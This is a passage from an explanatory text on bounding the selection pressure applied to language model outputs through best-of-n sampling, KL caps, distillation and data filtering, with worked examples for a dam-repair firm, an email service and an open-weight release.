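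For a designer with few queries and high stakes, the fourth step ends with selection at inference. Suppose an engineering firm asks a model for 200 dam repair plans a year. Drawing 640 candidates for each plan means generating 128,000 answers a year, which takes little compute compared with a training run. The firm can sample from the unchanged imitator and return a random plan from the ten that the reward model scores highest. This keeps the maximum ratio at 640/10 = 64, and the firm doesn't have to trust the reward model for that limit to hold.

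An engineer should also review each plan, and the firm has to account for the redraws. If the engineer rejects one plan in five and the system selects again, the plans that pass can be up to 80 times as likely as under the base. Picking from the top 13 instead of the top ten lowers that limit to about 62.

A company that writes a million email subject lines a day has the opposite problem. A bad subject line does little harm, so a KL cap is reasonable, but best-of-64 would require generating 64 million subject lines a day. The company can run best-of-64 on a small share of requests while it checks the reward model, then distil the result. Under the compute assumptions given earlier, the distilled model would save as much compute as its training used after about three and a half hours of full traffic.

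The company might prefer to distil best-of-32 into the model and use best-of-2 at inference. Ideally, this matches best-of-64 while generating only two answers per request, and the company can immediately switch off the small part of the selection done at inference. Real distillation is imperfect, so the company should estimate the divergence from several thousand outputs and stop training when it reaches the cap.

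A developer who releases the weights can't reserve part of the budget for inference, because each user decides how many answers to draw and how to choose among them. If the developer caps the total ratio at 512 and expects users to choose among up to 64 answers, training can use a ratio of at most 8. Imitating the best eighth of the demonstrations would stay within that limit, if the imitation is accurate. With a total cap of 64, the expected selection by users would take up the whole budget, and the developer should release the plain imitator.

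Even this allowance fails if users draw more answers or fine-tune the model. The developer should therefore put more effort into making dangerous outputs rare in the base policy. It can do this by removing harmful demonstrations and, for dangerous knowledge, filtering the pretraining data by topic. O'Brien and colleagues found this filtering much harder to undo than safeguards added later.
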